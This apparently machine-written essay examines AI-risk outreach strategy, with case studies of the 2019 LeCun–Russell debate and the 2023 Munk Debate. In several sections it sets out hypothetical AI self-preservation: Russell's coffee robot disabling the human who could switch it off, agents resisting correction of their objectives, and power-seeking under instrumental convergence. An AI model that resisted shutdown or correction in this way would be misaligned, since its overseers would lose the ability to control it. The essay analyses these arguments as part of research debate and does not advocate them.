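# Whether AI safety outreach should target famous skeptics or the researchers around them

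## The choice between persuading famous skeptics and persuading other researchers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, comparably severe loss of humanity's future. The people who build AI disagree about whether this possibility deserves serious attention. Those who worry start from the fact that developers train a system on data and feedback until its behaviour scores well, but cannot fully predict how it will behave afterwards. A capable system with a goal that nobody intended might then resist correction. Worried researchers expect this of systems with many different goals, since an agent can achieve very little once someone switches it off. They call the general claim "instrumental convergence", meaning that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. According to the *International AI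 Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers, humans could lose control of a system if it was capable enough, tended to use its capabilities against its overseers, and was deployed with the access to do so. Skeptics doubt that these conditions will ever occur together, or expect engineers to catch the problem first.

Experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. Most researchers' estimates are much closer to LeCun's. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares (2026) use as a benchmark in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer was 5% and the mean was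 16.2%, so a minority must have given high figures.

Some researchers object to how surveys ask about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions assumed the worried point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In mid-2024 they instead asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry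 more about disinformation. Both are old for this field, and opinion may have changed since. But they suggest researchers who are focused on other concerns more than researchers who have heard the case for existential risk and rejected it.

Outreach means deliberately trying to get such researchers to consider the case for AI risk, through conversation, debate, reading or training. Safety researchers, nonprofit staff and some eminent academics do it. Skeptics also tell colleagues and the public that the warnings are overblown, and they may be right. Calculations below that count "converts" to the worried side are done from the point of view of people who do outreach, and a skeptic could do the same calculations with the signs reversed.

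Those people have limited time and credibility, and can use them on different targets. An entrenched skeptic is an eminent researcher who has publicly and repeatedly rejected existential risk from AI, and so would have a lot to lose by reversing. LeCun is the obvious example. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the only one of the three not deeply concerned about AI's risks. A skeptic's followers are his or her students, colleagues and professional audience, whether or not they share the skeptic's view. Onlookers are people who watch or read an exchange without taking part.

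### The case for approaching the leaders

A public reversal is a known researcher's open statement that they have changed their position on AI risk. Such reversals are attractive because persuading one famous person also gets the attention of everyone who follows that person's work, with little extra effort. The reversals of Hinton and Bengio in 2023 drew more attention than any number of doctoral students changing their minds would have.

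Authority matters as well as reach, because skeptics have often dismissed the worry on the basis of who holds it. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that the people who feared superintelligence were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the fear was "very much a fringe argument." A Turing Award winner who shared the fear could not be dismissed as an outsider to the field. Machine learning researchers who reviewed introductory readings for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* repeatedly complained that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches. This only partly supports the argument from authority, because they asked to hear from colleagues, and a competent colleague need not be famous.

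A famous skeptic's reversal can also make it safer for other researchers to voice concerns they already have. A junior researcher who privately worries about extinction has to guess how a hiring committee would react, and the topic still sounds like science fiction to many people. If enough researchers keep quiet for this reason, the field looks more dismissive to each of them than it is. An eminent colleague who speaks up reduces the risk for all of them. On this account, a reversal could have a large effect without changing anyone else's mind, because people would start to share opinions they already held. It is hard to establish how many researchers hold such opinions, because the same career concerns discourage them from saying so.

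Simulations give this picture of influence only mixed support. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) modelled populations of 10,000 in which each person adopts an idea once a certain share of their contacts have adopted it. With the threshold at 18%, somebody with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, while somebody with six waits for a second. Well-connected people are therefore hard to influence. Under most conditions, large cascades spread through easily influenced people, and it mattered surprisingly little who started them. In one setting, members of the most influential tenth directly influenced twice as many people as the average person did, but set off cascades that were barely larger. The exceptions came in networks with a few extremely influential members, near the edge of the conditions under which cascades can happen at all.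 There, influential starters set off cascades more than ten times the average size.

It is unclear how far this applies to a field like machine learning. Watts and Dodds deliberately left out people whose influence runs through the media, and a skeptic who gives newspaper interviews is partly one of those. In their model, nobody argues against the idea, and holdouts are just people who have not adopted it yet. An entrenched skeptic argues against it in talks, posts and interviews, so persuading one would remove an opponent as well as add an ally.

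### The case for approaching the followers

Researchers who follow famous skeptics have less to lose by changing their minds, since a graduate student who has never published an opinion on AI risk can adopt one without retracting anything. Many researchers also seem not to have encountered the arguments in detail. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning training or experience and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among the academics, the figure was 70%. The respondents least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned.

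The correlation between knowing the vocabulary of AI safety and being concerned does not establish that explanation would produce concern, because people who are already worried go and read about the subject. Safety researchers, about 9% of Field's sample, both know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, which would produce some of the correlation by itself. And in the audience that Kestin and Soares polled at Harvard University, how much people had previously heard about the arguments had no significant correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was when they arrived. Field does show that opinion among researchers is less settled than the public quarrel suggests. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must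 have agreed with both statements. They look like better prospects for outreach than someone who has spent years defending one answer.

There are also far more followers than leaders, so someone who talks to a hundred of them can learn from the first twenty conversations and do the rest better, while a famous skeptic may give them only one chance. Followers will also eventually run the field, reviewing papers, hiring staff and choosing research topics after today's leaders retire. But a doctoral student may need a decade or more to gain real authority, so this second argument carries little weight for anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner than that.

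Approaching followers also carries risk. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, warns that a hostile approach makes a researcher more likely to reject later, better ones, on the ground that they have already heard the argument and found it stupid. A clumsy campaign could therefore make much of its audience harder to persuade.

### A rough comparison

Suppose that the only aim is to increase the number of researchers who take the risk seriously. Let *p* be the chance that an approach to a leader produces a public reversal, *r* the share of colleagues who then change their own view because of it, and *N* the number of those colleagues. The expected number of converts is

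*p* × *r* × *N*.

The same hours spent on followers would yield

number of conversations × chance that each succeeds.

With invented numbers, if *p* is 0.5%, *r* is 2% and *N* is 5,000, approaching the leader gives 0.005 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 0.5 expected converts. If the same hours would allow 100 conversations with followers, each with a 5% chance of success, the expected number is 5. If the leader were sure to reverse, the expected number would be 100, so the leader is the better target only when *p* is above 5%.

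None of these figures is based on data, and the answer is sensitive to them. If 20% of colleagues would follow a reversal instead of 2%, the break-even chance falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the two routes come out equal. If 2% of the conversations with followers backfire as Byrnes describes, their net yield drops from 5 to 3. The average also doesn't show how much the two gambles differ. On the invented figures, 199 of every 200 approaches to a leader produce no converts, and the other produces a hundred.

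The calculation leaves out the people whom converts go on to persuade, but this doesn't undervalue persuading the leader, because the omission applies to both sides. If every convert brings in one more, both totals double and the break-even point stays the same. A more serious flaw is that the calculation treats all converts as equal. A convert who directs a large laboratory or advises legislators can do things that a hundred students cannot, so a person who cares mainly about company decisions or legislation should not judge by the number of converts.

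The calculation for a public exchange needs another term for the onlookers: the number of people watching, multiplied by the difference between the share who become more concerned and the share who become less so. This term can easily outweigh the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3,000 researchers watch a debate, and 4% become more worried while 5% become less so. The net loss is 30 researchers, far more than the half a convert expected from the leader's possible reversal. Such a loss could happen because the skeptic argues better on the day or has the better case.

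Kestin and Soares made a small measurement of this kind. In March 2026 Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, gave a talk at Harvard and took questions from the audience and from Kestin, a physicist there. They polled the audience before and after, and could match both responses for 89 people. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimate. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised it and none lowered it. Among the ten who rated their prior exposure to the arguments as expert-level, none raised it and two lowered it.

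Two people out of ten is far too few to show that experts react against such events. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the two people who ran the survey had just given the talk, and there was no committed opponent on stage. Still, the gradient is a reason not to assume that a result from the general public applies to machine learning researchers.

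### Persuasion and demonstration

Two people can argue about AI risk to change each other's minds (persuasion) or to show a third party how the argument goes (demonstration). These aims call for different conduct, and a debate may fail at one but succeed at the other. For example, a debate that changes neither speaker's mind can still change the minds of many onlookers.

The venue is usually the easiest sign of whom an argument is meant to persuade. A private call or a document that nobody else sees can only be for the participants. A moderated event with an audience vote is for the audience, and it makes persuasion harder because a speaker who concedes a point does so in public. When the venue is ambiguous, as on social media, the fit of the arguments is a better guide. Someone who wants to move a particular skeptic will look for that person's cruxes, the questions whose answers would change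 his or her view on the main dispute, and will spend time on technical objections that bore everyone else. Someone addressing onlookers will choose the simplest version of the case and answer the objections a listener is likely to have, whether or not the opponent holds them. The Harvard event was plainly aimed at onlookers, since Kestin put to Soares counterarguments and common questions he had collected beforehand from colleagues and from people in AI safety.

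What the participants said they wanted is also evidence of whom they were trying to persuade, especially if they said it before they knew the result. Someone who failed to persuade a skeptic has a reason to say afterwards that they were never really trying to. Many exchanges have both purposes, and an open letter to a colleague may be a sincere attempt to persuade both the colleague and other researchers.

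### Four questions for each case

Outreach attempts range from a comment thread to months of private discussion, and people report their success in very different ways. Asking the same four questions about each attempt makes them comparable.

1. Who was addressed? The named opponent may not be the person for whom the speaker chose the arguments.
2. Who moved, and in which direction? The skeptic, the worried party and the onlookers can each move separately, and the worried party may be the one who ought to.
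3. How did anyone measure it? A vote in the hall, an anonymous survey and a public statement capture different things, and an answer given on the way out of a lecture may not last until the following month.
4. What would have happened anyway? The counterfactual effect of an effort is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

The fourth is the hardest to answer. The two polls at Harvard were only about an hour apart, so it is reasonable to credit the event with most of the change, even if the change may have been brief. But a researcher who publicly reverses their position may have spent the previous year talking to worried colleagues, and will also have watched AI systems improve during that year. We can't observe whether they would have changed their mind without the conversations.

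## The 2019 written exchange between Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell

In September 2019 several well-known AI researchers argued about existential risk in the comments under a public Facebook post by LeCun. The post linked to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American opinion piece by LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that people who expect intelligent machines to seek power are confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems didn't evolve that way and have only the goals that people set. They worried more about weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

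Their article did not discuss instrumental convergence, which requires no instinct. A commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed this out and wrote that he had never seen LeCun address it. He argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would interfere with making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then joined in. A reader later copied the discussion to a forum for AI safety researchers under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

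### Russell's coffee robot

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent's best plan must include pressing the button, even though nobody has programmed in hatred, ambition or a wish to survive.

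Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that there is a 10% chance of the human switching the agent off before it delivers. The expected rewards are:

leave the human alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

disable the human: 1

An agent that maximises expected reward presses the button that disables the human, even if the chance of a shutdown is only 0.1%, because its expected reward is 1 if it presses and 0.999 if it doesn't. This assumes that pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing it delays the coffee, and the delay reduces the reward by 1%, the agent presses only when the chance of a shutdown is above 1%.

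Now suppose the designer subtracts a penalty *c* for disabling the human, so that doing so yields 1 − *c*. This is less than 0.9 whenever *c* is above 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent leaves the human alone and accepts the 10% chance of failure.

The designer has to get the size of the penalty right. If the coffee is worth 100 instead of 1, disabling the human gains the agent 10, and a penalty of 0.2 is too small to deter it. The designer also has to think of everything that deserves a penalty. An agent that can lock the human out of the room that contains the switch still gets its full reward, unless the designer also penalised locking doors. Richard Mallah, another participant, made this second point in the thread, writing that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

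### LeCun's five replies and Zador's objection

Bengio asked LeCun how he would answer Russell. LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and then you can turn it off.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved in ways they had not foreseen.
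4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the bad one would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply works for a robot fetching a single cup of coffee, but not for Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. It also implies that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off until it has delivered the coffee. The safeguards in the second reply are the same thing as the penalty in the worked case.

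LeCun did not discuss a difficulty with the third. An agent that expects someone to change its objective so that it no longer fetches coffee has the same reason to prevent the change as it would to prevent a shutdown, because it would lose the same reward. So designers would need an agent that accepts correction as well as a mechanism for correcting it. The physical attack and the second machine are fallbacks for when safeguards have failed, and they depend on people noticing the failure in time. The second machine also has to be safe.

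Zador disputed the claim that disabling the human is optimal. He wrote that a robot that is not omnipotent takes a serious risk by killing people, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the worked example, if attacking the human carries a 20% chance that somebody destroys the robot first, the attack yields only 0.8, so the robot does better to leave the human alone. An omnipotent robot would have endless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

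Russell answered that he had specified the problem and that changing it did not refute him. Zador replied that 642 and −638 are a solution if the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, but not a natural or likely one. Zador was right that the toy problem shows little about how often killing would be a sensible plan in the real world. But his force field would also stop anyone from switching the robot off, which Russell pointed out is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that robots would kill people, but almost none to doubt that people could lose control of them.

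### Why winning the coffee argument did not settle the dispute

Russell's coffee argument is conditional. If a capable agent maximises a fixed goal that leaves out something people care about, it has a reason to stop them from switching it off. LeCun was predicting that engineers will include safeguards and repair the ones that fail. Both claims can be true. In the worked case, the agent disables the human when there is no penalty and leaves the human alone when the penalty is 0.2, so the arithmetic is not evidence of how often real designers will set the penalty too low. LeCun wrote that he understood instrumental convergence, but that it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible objectives.

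Some of Russell's evidence about designers came from LeCun's own employer, Facebook. To show that people can change a bad objective, LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. Facebook's platform was not superintelligent, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people, and competent engineers had still given it a bad goal. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had taken measures when bad side effects appeared.

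The Facebook episode is a good counterexample to the idea that only a fool would give a powerful system the wrong objective, which supports Russell. But people also noticed the problem and fixed it, as LeCun predicted. The software did nothing to stop Facebook's engineers from editing it, so the case provides no evidence about systems that would resist such changes.

Bengio did the most to find out where the two sides differed. After the first round he summarised both positions and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, the two sides disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, not about how machines behave. Neither LeCun nor Zador addressed the figure. Zador accepted much of the summary and agreed that aligning AI with human values is important and unsolved, but he still called killer robots a distraction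 from more serious issues. LeCun replied that societies have for millennia designed objectives for superhuman entities, such as corporations, by passing laws.

Later LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of dangerous ones. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces examples and another judges them. Bengio objected that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge exploits it by producing only one kind of output. LeCun also complained that without any visible path to autonomous machines they were "arguing about the sex of angels", which in 2019 was more a reason to postpone the question than an answer to it.

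Near the end, LeCun wrote that he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they might disagree about something close to a crux, the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective, that nobody could modify, and that was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. Bengio answered that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react. The copied thread ends there, without a reply from LeCun.

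*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, bears directly on this disagreement. It studies a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the plan when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone.

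The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let an unaccompanied toddler shut it down. The proposal is still close to what LeCun asked for, since he and Russell both wanted machines whose objectives people could correct. Bengio praised the proposal in the thread. LeCun wrote that future systems would need a trainable part in their objective, but he and Russell never compared the two ideas.

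### Later versions of both arguments

A month later, a reader tried to strengthen LeCun's case in the post *Fetch The Coffee!*. It contrasts a simple coffee machine on wheels, which is too limited to be very dangerous, with a general-purpose servant that can act on almost any request. To fetch coffee well, the servant has to work out whose coffee it is, how much to bring, and why it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills. A machine that can work all this out from general principles would probably also work out that killing someone is not part of the job. General intelligence may therefore bring some safety with it. A commenter objected that understanding a request is different from caring about it. A servant built to satisfy requests might understand what people want and still do best by creating beings whose requests are easier to satisfy.

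Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the steps more carefully. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve many goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. These values work like the penalty in the coffee case. Russell's robot has no such values, so we can't infer from it what an agent with many values would do.

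Thorstad argues that modern systems have absorbed such values. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This supports LeCun's side a little, since nobody had to list that action in advance. But a chatbot's answer to an ethics question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

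*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds important truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they give, so the idea does not predict what the agent will do. It predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Russell's argument may therefore predict little about the systems LeCun had in mind in 2019, but more about the far more powerful systems that worry Russell.

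### Tone and history

LeCun and Russell had quarrelled before. In March 2017 Vanity Fair published Maureen Dowd's article about Elon Musk's fear of AI (Fortune, 2017). In it Russell called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" and said people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms". Two and a half years later, LeCun quoted this passage in the thread and complained that Russell had called him stupid. The passage LeCun quoted does not contain that word, but it is a natural reading.

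Neither man made it easier for the other to concede. Russell said that his point "cannot be addressed", asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 no longer made 4, and told Zador that the National Rifle Association would approve of his protector robots. LeCun described the designers in Russell's scenario as "ridiculously stupid". To concede, LeCun would have had to admit that he was wrong and had needed the simple explanation, on his own Facebook page, in front of his followers, under an article he had just published. In the comments on *Fetch The Coffee!*, its author wrote that someone with Russell's views would be wise not to call opponents stupid when the argument may depend on subtle points about language and competence.

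Tone alone does not explain the result, though. The old insult did not stop LeCun from looking for common ground, since he addressed his list of agreements to Russell. Bengio was courteous throughout, but LeCun did not accept his main worry either. Politeness may have helped clarify the disagreement, but it was not enough to end it.

### Whom the exchange was for, and who moved

Anyone could read the thread, which suggests demonstration. Russell's coffee robot example also suits onlookers, because it is short and memorable and addresses a common objection. It was less suited to LeCun, who said he already understood it. Bengio's contributions look more like persuasion. He asked LeCun for his view, checked with him that he had summarized it correctly, and raised a technical objection about adversarial networks that would mean little to most readers.

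LeCun's argument changed during the exchange, but his conclusion did not. In the article, he argued that machines would have no survival instinct, but in the thread he granted that a robot might have a temporary reason to protect itself and relied on safeguards instead. It is impossible to tell whether Russell persuaded him or only got him to state a view he already held. As of 2026, he still dismisses the danger. Bengio, who publicly changed his mind in 2023, was already uneasy in the exchange. He thought it unclear whether people could solve the problem for certain, but reasonable to hope they could.

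Zador is the last of the 15 authors listed on a 2024 plan for using neuroscience to make AI safer (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* includes loss of control over advanced agents among its concerns and focuses mainly on future agentic systems. In 2019, Zador and LeCun had written that even in the worst case robots would remain under human command. But Mineault and colleagues do not credit the thread with changing anyone's view, five years had passed, and a co-author need not agree with every sentence. Zador had also said in the thread that alignment was an unsolved problem.

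Nobody polled the onlookers, so the best evidence about them comes from the forum where the thread was copied. Most of its members already knew the worried side's arguments. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, reviewed the thread when members were choosing the best posts of 2019. He thought that nobody had significantly changed their mind and that the debate was not very illuminating. He also feared that it would disorient newcomers, because no one had defined the question properly. He thought the participants should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and beliefs about what the agent's goal might be.

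Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had nominated the thread, though he agreed that it did not stand well on its own. He thought it could help people who knew the subject understand the human reasons the field was not converging on safety, and could show newcomers what its leaders believed. Turner accepted the first reason and rejected the second. Turner had a stake in this, since he was working on a formal theory that he thought would have cleared up the confusion. But the participants did talk past each other for much of the thread, and a newcomer could easily have concluded that the dispute was about whether robots have emotions.

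One forum reader wrote that the thread had helped move them towards thinking that most of the danger lies in subtle alignment problems, because people would notice the obvious ones. LeCun had been making roughly the same argument about obvious problems. So the clearest recorded change of mind came from someone who took the risk seriously and moved partly towards the skeptic's view. Turner also softened his criticism of LeCun. His review had ridiculed LeCun's remark that instrumental sub-goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. LeCun's evidence was that non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate. When a commenter asked what was wrong with the remark, Turner said that LeCun was overselling the evidence but that, on reflection, the remark did not deserve such strong ridicule.

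The exchange also gave Turner's research a public claim to argue against. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like people. The paper proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A simple case shows why. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3. Turner had begun this work before the exchange, so the exchange did not prompt it.

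The paper reached some researchers whom a Facebook argument might have missed. A colleague told Turner that they often gave it to researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because a formal conference paper suited that audience better than older essays on the subject. Turner later decided that the paper's focus on optimal behaviour was misleading, because a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it.

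## The Munk Debate of June 2023 and its audience vote

LeCun and Bengio argued about existential risk again on 22 June 2023, almost four years after their exchange on Facebook, this time on stage in Toronto. The event was one of the Munk Debates, a series on public issues that a Canadian charity has run since 2008, and it sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate.

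### What each side argued

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the conversations. Tegmark told him that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people drove other species extinct by clearing forests for money. A murderous person might give orders to an obedient system. Finally, companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control or needed. On stage he granted that engineers can make weaker technologies safe by trial and error, but denied that this would work for machines far smarter than people.

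Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason why people could not build something as intelligent. He thought this might take a few years or a few decades. Such a machine could do great harm in the wrong hands, or escape control through instrumental convergence, as in Russell's coffee example.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making turbojets reliable. He said engineers would start with systems about as smart as a mouse, check that they behaved, and only then build smarter ones. He also argued that if bad people had powerful AI, good people would have more of it. Mitchell saw no scientific evidence of an existential threat, and thought that a machine that destroyed humanity through a misunderstanding would lack the common sense that intelligence requires. She also said that talk of extinction distracts from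 disinformation and bias.

### The vote

In the first vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When asked, 92% said the debate could change their minds. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the voting app failed for the second vote and Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He then called the result a draw for the time being and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot within 24 hours.

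The emailed ballots were 64% for the motion and 36% against. A reader copied these totals from the organisers' website into the comments on a post by Von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The post gives 61% to 39%, the figures Von Wendt saw at the end of the video before the organisers published their tally.

Accounts also differ on how much the skeptics gained. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives four points, as did the tally that the reader copied. The organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now gives three. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall in support from 67.4% to 63.6% would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded totals, 67% and 64%, are three points apart.

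LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates give victory to whichever side gains votes during the debate, which rewards the speakers' performance. Bengio and Tegmark had the majority before the debate and kept it, with nearly two thirds of the voters still thinking that AI posed an existential threat. "The skeptics won" can therefore easily mislead someone who does not know the rule.

The ballot is also a weak measure of how the audience's views changed. Von Wendt points out that nobody knows how many people replied. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's opponents returned the ballot and only 44% of its supporters did. For every 100 people in the audience, there would be 16.5 ballots against and about 29.5 for, so support would appear to have fallen to 64%. Chance could also produce the swing. If 500 people picked at random had replied, the margin of error would be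 about four points, which is larger than the swing. The organisers had also published a wrong result in 2018 and corrected it the next day.

### How many people changed their minds

Munk Debates (2023) summarised the outcome by writing that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. That confuses the net shift with the number of people who switched. In an audience of 1,000 that starts with 670 supporters and 330 opponents, very different amounts of switching give the same final vote:

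| Supporters who left | Opponents who joined | Total who switched | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 (3%) | 64% |
| 130 | 100 | 230 (23%) | 64% |
| 360 | 330 | 690 (69%) | 64% |

The last row, in which every opponent changes sides, is the arithmetical limit and not a realistic possibility. But the published totals fit both the first row, in which the debate hardly affected anyone, and the second, in which it changed nearly a quarter of the votes. The Harvard poll of 2026 avoided this problem by matching each person's two answers.

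A yes-or-no vote also misses people who became more or less confident without changing sides, and it was unclear what a "yes" meant. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Tegmark thought the chance from AI was above 10%. Someone who thinks it is 1% has no obvious way to vote. The final speech for the motion included the argument that even a small chance counts as a threat. A listener who thought the chance was 1% could have switched to "yes" after accepting this argument, or to "no" after accepting Mitchell's warning against exaggeration, without changing that estimate.

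A few onlookers described reactions that don't match the vote. One commenter on Von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best arguments and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark. The commenter still moved towards Bengio's view, mostly because the skeptics had only made points the commenter already knew and accepted. Von Wendt, who is firmly on the worried side, thought better of LeCun after the debate but had not changed position on the risk.

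### Why the worried side lost ground

The motion may have lost support partly because it started with about twice as many supporters as opponents. If everyone in the hall had the same 9% chance of switching, about six out of every 100 people would leave the motion's side and three would join it, a net loss of three. Two equally persuasive teams could therefore have produced this result.

The swing was also small for the series. In the 32 other Munk Debates with a recorded result up to November 2026, the median swing was six points, and 12 of them had a smaller swing than the AI debate. The side opposing the motion won 19 of the 30 that were not draws. This could be chance, or bold motions may be easier to attack than to defend.

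Many viewers attributed the result to what the speakers did. Some complained that Bengio and Tegmark never clearly explained how a catastrophe would happen. In the podcast *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster criticised Tegmark for offering no credible mechanism for extinction. Some people who agreed with Tegmark shared this criticism and wanted a step-by-step scenario. He described three routes by which people might lose control, but said much less about how they would then die.

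Listeners who find a flaw in one step of a detailed scenario may dismiss the whole idea. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who warned about hostile outreach, discussed this with readers after writing an analysis of the debate. In a debate, he would say that developers are on course to build AIs that amount to a new intelligent species, that nobody has a good way to check whether such AIs have our interests at heart, and that there may eventually be billions of them. He thinks this is enough to make the possibility of extinction worth considering. One reader called it the most convincing version of the argument but still did not believe it.

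Byrnes's main criticism was that the two sides talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that someone would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer can truthfully say that fires rarely spread through modern cities, but the fire chief has to take the possibility extremely seriously, because the chief's work is the reason they rarely spread. A listener who expected engineers to succeed could therefore have voted either way.

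Byrnes also thought that the speakers kept changing the subject. They argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion didn't specify a date or a type of AI. They argued about regulation, although a problem can be serious without justifying any particular law. Mitchell's point about distraction concerned priorities and assumed that the motion was false, since a large chance of extinction would deserve attention even if it distracted people from bias. Both sides also argued in ways that conveyed an attitude, which Byrnes thought was probably good for winning the debate but bad for finding the truth.

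These faults explain well why the debate clarified so little, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in support, because Byrnes found most of them on both sides. The argument about when dangerous AI might arrive may have hurt the worried side more. Byrnes thought Bengio came close to conceding that people should worry only if dangerous AI is less than 20 years away, which would let a listener reject the motion just by expecting slower progress. In his interview with Griffiths, Bengio had said he would worry even if it was 20 years away, because society takes decades to respond to problems such as climate change.

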